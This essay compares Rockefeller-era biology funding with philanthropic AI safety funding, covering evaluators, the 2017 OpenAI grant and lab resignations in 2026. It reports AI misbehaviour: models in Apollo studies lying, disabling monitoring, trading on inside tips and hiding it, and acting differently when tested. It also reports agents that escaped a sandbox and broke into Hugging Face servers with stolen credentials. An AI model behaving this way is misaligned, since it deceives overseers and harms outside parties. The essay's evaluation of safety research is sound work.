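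The greatest practical benefit of Weaver's time at the Foundation may have been his help with penicillin, which he hadn't planned. The Foundation had supported Howard Florey's research at Oxford since 1936, with grants totalling $41,500. In the spring of 1941, Weaver was in London on war work when Florey asked to see him. Florey was convinced that penicillin could be a major new drug, but he could make only tiny amounts, and British industry was too busy with the war to help. Weaver arranged a grant for him to visit the United States, where companies with experience of fermentation could grow the mould on a large scale. The drug mattered so much to the war that Florey might have found another way to make the trip, but the grant allowed him to go that year.

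### Leaving the field

In 1951 Weaver presented his plan for leaving molecular biology and turning to agriculture. By then industry was paying for more of the work, and federal money had replaced the Foundation's as the main support for basic medical research in the United States. CSPO says the federal takeover happened against Weaver's advice and "fervent desire". He kept funding biology for a time, and the grant to Monod's department came three years after the plan.

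Molecular biology grew quickly after the Foundation began to leave the field, so by the 1950s it no longer depended on one patron. In the late 1930s it still did. If Weaver had moved to agriculture in 1939, Perutz and Delbrück would both have lost their support when they badly needed it.

The Foundation came back to molecular biology in 1984 with a programme on rice. Plant scientists then had no map of rice DNA and did not know whether they could add genes to it. They had a map by 1988 and had moved a gene into rice by 1990. When the programme ended in 2000, more than 700 scientists from about 30 countries had taken part.

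## What AI safety funding has returned so far

Weaver assessed the biology programme more than thirty years after it began, when he could point to a long list of Nobel Prizes. Open Philanthropy only started funding AI safety in 2015, and the field has no comparable prizes. One can still trace the funding behind a few results, although AI companies have paid for so much of the research that the donors' share is often hard to separate.

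### Apollo Research and METR

Apollo Research tests AI models for signs that they might deceive the people in charge of them. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, when the organisation was a few weeks old. Open Philanthropy later added $2,178,700 for general support, bringing the total to $3.7 million.

Within months Apollo had prepared a demonstration for the British government's AI Safety Summit, in which a language model played a stock trader under pressure to make money. The model received an illegal inside tip, traded on it, and hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. Apollo Research (2024) lists the demonstration among its first-year results, along with three papers on interpretability.

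The start-up grant probably mattered a good deal, since a new organisation with no track record has few sources of money. But METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, suggests that Open Philanthropy was not the only possible source. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR then raised its money elsewhere, and says its first large-scale funding came from the Audacious Project, a funding collective based at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) lists the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott among the collective's members.

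METR also thanks the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European Union's AI office. It does not name Open Philanthropy as a donor. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models.

METR is a result of philanthropy in general, and Open Philanthropy can claim only some of the credit for METR's earliest stage. Open Philanthropy has a much stronger claim to credit for Apollo.

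### Research on scheming and reward-seeking

Much of Apollo's research concerns scheming. In a December 2024 study listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, its staff gave each of six frontier models a goal, told it firmly to pursue that goal, and let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Several models then schemed, for example by switching off a monitoring system or lying about what they had done. The study showed that these models could scheme, but it gave little idea of how often they would in ordinary use, because the researchers had pushed them hard.

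In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a test of training meant to prevent such behaviour. OpenAI taught its model o3 a set of rules against covert action and trained it to reason about them before acting. The share of tests in which the model acted covertly fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model often identified the situation as a test, and it acted covertly less often when it did, which may account for some of the improvement.

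In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI published a study of a more basic question. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model could learn to do the job well, or to do whatever the grader scores highly. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

The researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version to believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that models can come to favour the grader even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

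This is close to a problem Karnofsky described in 2016, when he worried about systems that pursue their reward signal at the expense of what people want. He could only reason about it then, but ten years later researchers could measure a version of it in a real model. The result comes from one run of one model, so it doesn't yet establish a general pattern in training. It also doesn't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave, because that model had safety training.

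OpenAI supplied the models and some of the researchers, and probably paid much of the cost. It could have run the experiment alone, but Apollo contributed several years' experience of designing such tests, largely funded by donors, and had less commercial interest in the result.

Interpretability is even harder to credit to donors, because frontier labs do a lot of it and investors now value it highly. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability company, for more than $5 billion.

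### Evaluators inside the labs

METR helped propose frontier safety policies, under which a developer tests how capable its models are and commits to stronger safeguards as they improve. Most major developers now have such a policy, according to METR's *Careers*. These policies are voluntary, and the companies would probably have adopted some safety rules anyway, but METR worked out an early version that others could copy.

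In 2026 METR and Apollo also gained much better access to the companies. Evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. An outside tester who sees only the finished model also can't tell whether the company's own monitoring works.

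METR first tried a broader kind of assessment in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six people, working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

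METR, an outside organisation that Anthropic had let into its offices, published two reports on the company in November. In one, it found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In the other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also questioned Anthropic's judgement, saying that those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

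Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of development, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether they affected its findings.

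OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements in November with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether monitors would notice the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

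The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked like ordinary contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Donors can take only part of the credit for these agreements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links the company's decision to a public commitment it had made the month before and to a White House accord that companies had signed. Recent incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments had added to the pressure. Anthropic is also using the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, so the labs could have hired someone even if METR and Apollo had never existed. But by autumn 2026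 donors had been paying people for several years to learn how to test models for dangerous behaviour, and those people could start almost immediately.

It is still unknown whether the evaluators will change what the companies do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangements may achieve little if the evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions.

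### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's most controversial AI grant went to OpenAI, then a non-profit, which was founded in 2015. Most of OpenAI's research aimed to make AI more capable. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving it $30 million over three years, to spend as it chose. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

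OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal, mainly for the sake of the partnership and much less for what the money would buy. Open Philanthropy (2017) wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI and employed leading researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It predicted that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on the risks. This was an excellent prediction, made when OpenAI was little known to the public.

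Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage research on alignment and on the policy problems that advanced AI might cause. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a leading lab with a serious safety effort would make the subject more respectable and give safety researchers somewhere to work. It knew it might disagree with OpenAI. The lab had at first emphasised distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought some discoveries might have to stay secret.

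Open Philanthropy disclosed some close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosure did not remove the conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers to decide which labs were most important, and two of them worked at one of those labs. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* lists him as an unpaid adviser and discloses his marriage to Daniela, which matters now that METR is assessing Anthropic.

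Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was very large for the field. It was eight times the size of the funder's October 2017 grant to MIRI, which *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records as $3,750,000 over three years. A 2017 blog post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the OpenAI grant exceeded all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. It argued that OpenAI had plenty of money and that the grant's real benefit to it was a respected funder's approval of it as a safety project.

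Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board when the organisation was a little over two years old and served for a few years. According to later accounts from the funder's side, he made room for safety and governance concerns and urged the other leaders to spend time on them. There is also a second-hand report that the seat led to good changes that staff are not free to describe. This defence is hard to assess because outsiders can't weigh secret benefits.

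OpenAI was more than a year old when it received the grant and would certainly have existed without it. Defenders of the grant think that OpenAI would otherwise have raised its next round of funding earlier and set up its for-profit company before 2019, or that its original donors, who had promised up to $1 billion, would have given more.

Critics reply that frontier research is partly luck and that money buys more attempts. By OpenAI's later account, it received only about $130 million in donations as a non-profit. Suppose each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. With $100 million, OpenAI would have had a 63 per cent chance of at least one such result (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and the $30 million grant would have raised this to 73 per cent. With the whole $1 billion, the chance would already have been above 99.9 per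 cent, and the grant would have made almost no difference.

The calculation is crude, since investors also respond to smaller signs of progress and to the people involved, but it shows why the two sides disagree. The defenders assume OpenAI could easily have replaced the $30 million, while the critics think money was scarce enough for the grant to matter. The complaint about approval would hold even if OpenAI had never needed the money.

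### How Open Philanthropy planned to judge its grants

Open Philanthropy intended to review the OpenAI grant informally each year and more thoroughly at the end of its three years. It planned to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and whether the two organisations still agreed about the risks from AI. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing those risks, or was becoming one with Open Philanthropy's help.

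These are sensible questions, but none was directly about whether the grant had sped up AI progress. A reviewer could have considered that as part of OpenAI's overall effect, but could easily have left it out. The plan also did not compare the grant with what the same $30 million might have achieved elsewhere. That sum would then have paid for more than five centres like the one Open Philanthropy had just funded at Berkeley.

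The Berkeley grant came with a numerical forecast of the centre's spending and reputation after two years. Anyone can later compare such a forecast with what happened, and a long series of them would show whether the staff who made them were overconfident. But the forecast doesn't measure whether the grant made AI safer, because the centre could spend as much as predicted and be well regarded without doing so.

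Funders also have trouble getting honest answers. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky worried that people who wanted money would not tell him when he was wrong. OpenAI's staff reviewed the public explanation of the 2017 grant before it appeared, which is normal practice but makes blunt criticism less likely. Weaver had an advantage here, at least in 1936, when he told his trustees that many of his grants had made very little difference.

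A better test is possible for some grants. MATS rejects most of the people who reach its last stage of selection, so its funders could compare those who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one, as a historian might with Weaver's applicants. This would still measure only careers and research, not whether the research had reduced any danger.

### Whether safety funding sped up AI

The wider charge is that people who feared advanced AI helped to build it. The OpenAI grant is one example, but critics can also point to a method of training AI from human preferences, which probably contributed more. Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in June 2017. People compare two pieces of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to behave in ways that this model scores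 highly.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" addressed a problem in alignment, how to teach an AI goals that are hard to write down. Its technique later helped OpenAI turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which answers questions and follows instructions. That made AI far more useful and brought in enormous investment. The paper appeared only three months after Open Philanthropy's grant, so the grant deserves little of the credit or blame.

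Recruitment may have had a similar effect. The labs hired people who had come to AI because they thought it might be dangerous, and some of them were very good at making it more capable. Anthropic's founders, who were worried about safety, added another frontier lab to the race. Warnings that AI might soon become extremely powerful also reached people who found the prospect attractive.

The usual reply is that the labs would have advanced anyway. Google and others had the money and strong reasons to make their models follow instructions, so someone would have found this training technique or another that worked about as well. If safety-minded people had refused to join the labs, the labs would have hired others who cared less about safety. It was also always easier to make AI more capable than to align it, so even a well-chosen safety effort could have helped capability more.

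Events at Anthropic in 2026 support both sides. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators access, and Altman responded by promising the same. A lab founded by people who cared about safety had thus put pressure on a competitor, roughly as the defenders had hoped. Then METR's staff went into Anthropic and found that it was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

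The reply is convincing about whether advanced AI would exist, but less so about when it would have arrived, and a fairly small change in timing could matter. About 600 people were working full time on technical AI safety in 2025, so with one month less to prepare, the field would lose 50 person-years of work. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, the $30 million OpenAI grant could have paid for 120 person-years. On these figures, if the grant brought dangerous AI forward by more than about two and a half months, the field lost more working time than the money could have paid for.

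Nobody knows whether it had an effect that large. Many companies were pursuing the same research, so it seems unlikely, though not absurd, that withholding $30 million would have caused a delay of two and a half months. The combined effect of the training technique, the recruits and the founding of Anthropic could easily have been larger, but each also benefited safety. There is no good estimate of the total harm or the total benefit, so a confident claim that safety funding did more harm than good, or the reverse, goes well beyond the evidence.

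### The two programmes at ten years

Weaver's programme was about ten years old in 1943, as Open Philanthropy's was in 2025. At that age, they had spent broadly similar amounts, adjusted for inflation. Weaver's division had an annual budget of $2–2.8 million in the years for which a figure is known, so it had perhaps $20–28 million over its first decade, or about $450–630 million in today's money. Open Philanthropy had spent about $690–860 million on AI safety. That total adds the 2025 figure to a rough estimate for earlier years, and the range depends on whether the estimate includes 2024. This comparison is an inference from the two records.

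| | Biology in 1943 | AI safety in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | The ultracentrifuge, heavy isotopes, X-ray pictures of proteins | Tests for scheming and reward-seeking, monitoring of AI agents |
| Findings | Genes control enzymes; bacteria mutate; the body constantly replaces its fat | Some models scheme when pushed; training can teach a model to please its grader |
| Ideas that had failed or faded | Wrinch's cyclols | Learning human values by observation, as a separate priority |
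| Still missing | What genes are made of, and their structure | A reliable way to align systems far more capable than people |

The biology findings look more durable than those from AI safety. Luria and Delbrück's result was about bacteria, which are much the same today, whereas the six models that Apollo tested in 2024 are already obsolete. The study of reward-seeking may last longer because it concerns how training works, but other researchers will need to replicate it in other models. AI safety has had more influence on practice than Weaver's programme had at the same age. The programme had produced few medical benefits by 1943, while most major AI developers already have safety policies of the kind METR proposed.

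Closing Weaver's programme in 1943 would have been a mistake, because the structure of DNA was ten years away and Max Perutz's structure of haemoglobin was sixteen. But a sceptic could have made a good case against Weaver at the time. Weaver had promised a science that would help people to control their behaviour, and his grantees were studying wool, mould and viruses in sewage. Perutz had worked on haemoglobin for six years and still could not calculate where its atoms were.

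An admirer of the programme could have been just as wrong, by concluding that it was about to explain heredity. This would have been a reasonable conclusion, since most biologists expected genes to be made of protein and the Foundation had paid for several of the best protein laboratories in the world. Avery's evidence that genes are made of DNA came a year later, from outside the programme.

Machine translation is a warning against optimism. In 1959, ten years after Weaver's memorandum, the field had specialists, government money and a well-publicised demonstration. It would have seemed to be doing well to anyone judging it only by people, tools and early results. The expert committee delivered its verdict against the field a few years later.

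Suppose that after ten years, 90 per cent of the fields that eventually succeed have those three things, but so do 60 per cent of the fields that eventually fail. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the successes, and all of the failures, still lack their main result at that point. Someone who began with even odds and treated the two observations as independent would weigh 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) for success against 0.6 (0.6 × 1) for failure, which makes the chance of success 57 per cent. The percentages are invented, but with any similar numbers, ten years of this kind of evidence would barely change a careful person's opinion.

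## Differences in aim, deadline and industry

The AI safety programme at ten years looks much like the biology programme at the same age, but the two funders had different kinds of aims. Weaver wanted knowledge, had decades to get it, and did not have to keep up with a fast-moving industry.

### Knowledge and prevention

Rees quotes four reasons that Dean Rusk, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation in the 1950s, gave for its choice of the life sciences: they would help people understand themselves, were close to medicine, seemed ready for a surge, and had less money than they deserved. None of these reasons depended on a particular discovery. Rusk recalled "exciting possibilities opening up in all directions", and the Foundation would have welcomed progress in any of them. It renewed Max Delbrück's fellowship when he switched from studying flies to studying phages. The plan to make human behaviour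 rational failed, but the programme still succeeded because biologists had found out how heredity works.

AI safety has less freedom because it exists to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its researchers could write excellent papers, train hundreds of students and still fail. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that the company is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). They said this after the number of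 technical AI safety researchers had grown about sixfold in seven years.

Suppose a programme works on ten problems and has a 90 per cent chance of solving each. A biology programme can expect nine discoveries and will look very successful. A safety programme that needs all ten solutions to prevent a disaster has only a 35 per cent chance of success (0.9¹⁰).

That may be too gloomy, because safeguards can back one another up. If five independent safeguards each have an even chance of stopping a dangerous action, at least one will stop it 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). But the safeguards may not be independent. Several layers should work well against accidents and clumsy models, but they would work less well against a model capable enough to recognise and evade them all, because they would then fail together.

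The difference in aim also makes the usual measures of success less informative. Nobel Prizes were a slow but fair test of Weaver's programme, because they reward discoveries, which is what he wanted. A prize committee could admire an alignment paper without knowing whether the method will work on systems that do not exist yet. Citations show that other researchers used a paper, but not that any developer changed a model because of it. A funder can use Open Philanthropy's early measure, the number of people working on the problem, to judge whether its recruitment is working, but the systems a field studies can get harder to control faster than the field grows.

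Even a decade without disaster would be weak evidence that safety research had worked. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Suppose the chance is 10 per cent if safety research achieves nothing and 5 per cent if it works. A decade without disaster is then 90 per cent likely if the research achieves nothing and 95 per cent likely if it works. Someone who began the decade 50 per cent confident that the research would work would end it only 51 per cent confident that it had.

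Estimates like Hubinger's are also uncertain. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 per cent when the question was specifically about this happening because people lost control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The answers evidently depended on the wording.

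A funder can learn more from smaller failures. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the incident as the start of a wider dispute about safety at the labs. In August OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks and then resumed under tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Recording such incidents and companies' responses measures prevention more directly than counting papers does, though imperfectly, because the number of known incidents also rises when people look harder for them.

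Weaver once worked on a project with an aim closer to that of AI safety. In the mid-1950s newspapers kept asking what atomic radiation would do to the human race, and experts contradicted one another. The Rockefeller trustees asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate. Weaver chaired its genetics committee, which included two opposing groups of geneticists, and in 1956 he got them all to support one report. Rees records that Americans generally accepted the report as an authoritative assessment of the genetic danger.

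The committee's work resembles that of evaluators such as METR more than anything in the molecular biology programme does. Its main product was a trustworthy public account of a hazard. But it relied on basic science. Geneticists could estimate the danger partly because of experiments like those in Delbrück's 1935 paper on radiation and mutations.

### The nineteen-year lag

On average, the laureates in George Beadle's count got Rockefeller help more than 19 years before their prizes. With the same lag, Open Philanthropy's 2016 grants, such as the one that launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, would lead to prizes in about 2035.

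In 2016, a result in 2035 might have been soon enough. Karnofsky then put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, which left a good chance that it would arrive after 2036. By 2026, many people close to the technology expected it much sooner. The Straits Times reports that AI leaders think systems will soon be able to design and train their successors with little human help. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coefficient Giving's staff thought very powerful systems might be a few years off. If these people are right, and AI can match or exceed human researchers by about 2030, a result in 2035 would come about five years too late.

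These statements may be wrong. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics see the companies' warnings partly as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. None of the statements is a careful forecast with a method others can check. But a funder can worry about a lag that runs to 2035 without being sure of a date around 2030.

The 19 years also overstate the wait for a discovery, because a prize comes later than the work it honours. The dates for three laureates show by how much:

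| Laureate | First support used here | Discovery | Nobel Prize | Discovery date if the grant were made in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Delbrück | 1937 | 1943, bacteria mutate | 1969 | 2022 |
| Max Perutz | 1939 | 1959, structure of haemoglobin | 1962 | 2036 |
| Jacques Monod | 1936 | 1961, how genes switch on and off | 1965 | 2041 |

Delbrück's discovery took six years. At that pace, a grant made in 2016 would have produced a major result by 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, while at Monod's pace the result would come in 2041. These three cases are not a fair sample (Delbrück won his Nobel Prize too late to be included in Beadle's count), but they suggest that times to discovery varied widely around the average. A funder with a deadline should consider how many of its projects could produce results as quickly as Delbrück's did.

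Preventing harm also requires somebody to use the discovery. Molecular biology took about forty years from the first grants to yield many direct practical uses, and the same delay after 2016 would run to 2056. AI companies can move much faster. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published their method of training AI from human preferences in 2017, and it was part of ChatGPT five years later. According to Transformer, AI researchers also get results quickly, while a publishable result in biology can take an entire six-year doctorate. Forty years is therefore probably too long an estimate for AI safety. But companies adopted training from human preferences because it made their products better, and they may be much slower to adopt a safeguard that makes a model less useful.

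Weaver worked differently under a deadline than he had in biology. In July 1940 he set up a section of a government research committee to improve the aiming of anti-aircraft guns. The existing aiming devices used gears and cams, and were too slow and inaccurate for modern planes. Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed an electrical device with several unproven parts. The army distrusted anything electrical in battle, but Weaver recommended going ahead, and in November his committee took over the technical supervision. Rees calls the finished device successful.

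In biology Weaver had supported dozens of projects and let scientists change direction. In this case he backed a single device for a single customer, the army, and had his section supervise the work. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years might learn more from this project than from the biology grants. The army had a great advantage, though, because it could test the device by firing at targets, while nobody can yet test a safeguard on a system far more capable than people.

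### When AI does some of the research

AI may shorten the lag by doing part of the research. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's models solved one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. METR found that AI development at Anthropic had doubled in speed. If safety research did the same, the nine years between 2026 and 2035 would shrink to four and a half, and the result would arrive in 2031.

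Weaver could add to a field only by finding people, persuading them and waiting for them to learn. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will probably finish in 2030 or later. But a funder can now pay for AI labour as soon as a company sells a suitable model, so grants for computing power can increase research within weeks. AI labour also makes experienced researchers more valuable than beginners, as the employers MATS interviewed expected. Favouring experienced researchers makes sense only if the deadline is close. If it is twenty years away, a field that stopped training beginners in 2026 would run out of experienced people.

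One reply is that AI speeds up its own development too. Suppose that, at the old pace, safety researchers need nine more years and developers need eight to build the system that the research is meant to make safe, so the research would be a year late. If AI doubles the speed of both, they need four and a half years and four, and the research is still half a year late.

Some work can't be hurried, though. Suppose two of the nine years of safety work are spent on tasks such as negotiating access to models and passing laws, which take as long as before. The research then takes five and a half years (7 ÷ 2 + 2) and is a year and a half late. But developers also have slow tasks, such as building data centres. If those take up three of their eight years, developers also need five and a half years (5 ÷ 2 + 3), and the two finish together. These figures are invented, but they show that whether a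 general speed-up helps or hurts depends on which side has more work that AI cannot accelerate. METR's measurement covers Anthropic's AI development as a whole, and there seems to be no equivalent for safety research.

Safety research may benefit less from AI. AI does best at research when someone can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof. This is true of some safety research, including much of the work on finding security flaws, but nobody knows how to check that a system more capable than people will remain trustworthy. Tests are also getting harder to interpret. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models can detect when they are being tested, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

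The labs also get the best AI assistants first. Nolan reports that on 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model at the time. Until OpenAI releases the new model, its own staff can use it in their research and most donor-funded researchers cannot. A foundation in the 1930s could buy a laboratory one of the first ultracentrifuges, but donors today cannot buy a model that its developer will not sell.

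### Commercial pressure on safety researchers

In the 1930s, no large industry was racing to build what molecular biologists studied. Drug companies sold hormones and vitamins, and Weaver took their spending into account when he chose his subjects. But nobody expected large profits from the structure of haemoglobin, and no company could have cut off Perutz's access to his crystals because it disliked his results.

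Frontier labs build the systems that AI safety researchers study and employ many of the researchers. They decide who may examine their best models, and they make money by releasing them. In September 2026, according to Nolan, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. The higher figure is about 2,000 times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety that year. The comparison is rough because a company's value is not an annual budget, but Weaver never dealt with an industry so much larger than his programme.

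A rich industry can greatly help a scientist. When American companies made more penicillin from Howard Florey's mould, Florey, the companies and patients all benefited. An AI lab that releases a more capable model will probably earn more too, but it may also increase the danger. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI dispute that safety and capability conflict, arguing that more powerful models also tend to follow their users' intentions better. That may be true most of the time, but Nolan adds that the consequences can be worse when a more powerful model does depart from those intentions.

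Commercial interests can also affect what lab researchers publish. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from the business. But around 2022 the companies began to restrict what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described lawyers, policy staff and communications staff searching papers for anything unflattering. The employee said that most of their comments were about appearances rather than rigour, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get through review. This is an anonymous account of one company, so it deserves only moderate weight. If it is accurate, it is another reason to distrust a count of papers, because the unpublished papers would tend to be those with bad news.

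### The dismissals and resignations of 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details, according to ABC News.

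Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to protect some secrets, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule for a good cause. But the dismissals' effect on other staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement over safety. Their colleagues now know that someone whose job included talking to an outside evaluator lost that job in a dispute over sensitive information. However, OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators partly fulfilled its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, which the three had urged it to keep.

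David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule, because the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

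Robinson's main argument, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that finding problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. This kind of trial and error worked very well for Weaver's scientists. When Delbrück had a bad idea, he lost only a day's work and a plate of bacteria. Karnofsky had once distrusted AI safety work because it offered so few chances to try something and adjust. AI companies now have many such chances, but some of their errors occur on other people's servers.

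Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a month earlier got far more attention, and more than 100 million people saw his posts. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data, and not on safety research. He did this work first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of competitors. He feared that it would eventually have to, because companies under pressure to race cut corners. He left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, so he had less reason than most to exaggerate the power of the company's technology, although he still had a stake in OpenAI.

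Fortune reports that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about Coxon. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". In February, however, it had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe.

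Public resignations are a biased sample of employees' views, because satisfied employees seldom publish their reasons for staying. Posts by Hubinger and Marks are better evidence. Both men still worked at Anthropic when they agreed with much of what Coxon said, so the worry is not limited to people who leave. Their posts also suggest that Anthropic's staff can criticise the industry quite freely. Marks said that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep the companies building AI.

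That fear makes the problem hard for any one company to solve. Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but worry that slowing down alone would only give someone else the lead. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those in the industry who asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Weaver never needed this kind of agreement, because the research he funded at Caltech was just as useful if Harvard did not take his money.

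### Which parts of the precedent carry over

Weaver's practice of supporting people before their value was widely recognised, as he did with Delbrück, carries over well to AI safety. Topics in the field go out of date quickly, so it is useful to support a person rather than a project. This support may also matter more now than it did then, because a researcher with a secure income outside the AI labs can publish bad news without losing a job or shares. However, funders need to be patient with the person rather than the method, because a funder who stuck with one method for twenty years could easily miss the deadline.

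The small reserve that the Foundation kept for unforeseen opportunities would suit AI safety even better than it suited biology, because AI moves faster. Weaver's preference for instruments applies only partly, because other laboratories could build and run their own ultracentrifuges without anyone's permission, while a test for scheming is of little use to someone who can't run it on the latest models. A donor that pays for new tests therefore also has to consider access, and may need to support the people who negotiate it or press for laws that require it.

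Neither Weaver's indifference to which discoveries came first nor his timetable carries over to AI safety. Gilliam ends his essay in FreakTakes with the investor Charlie Munger's remark that the big money is in the waiting. That was good advice for molecular biology, where Perutz could spend two decades on haemoglobin because the molecule was not changing. An AI safety result that takes as long may be useless.

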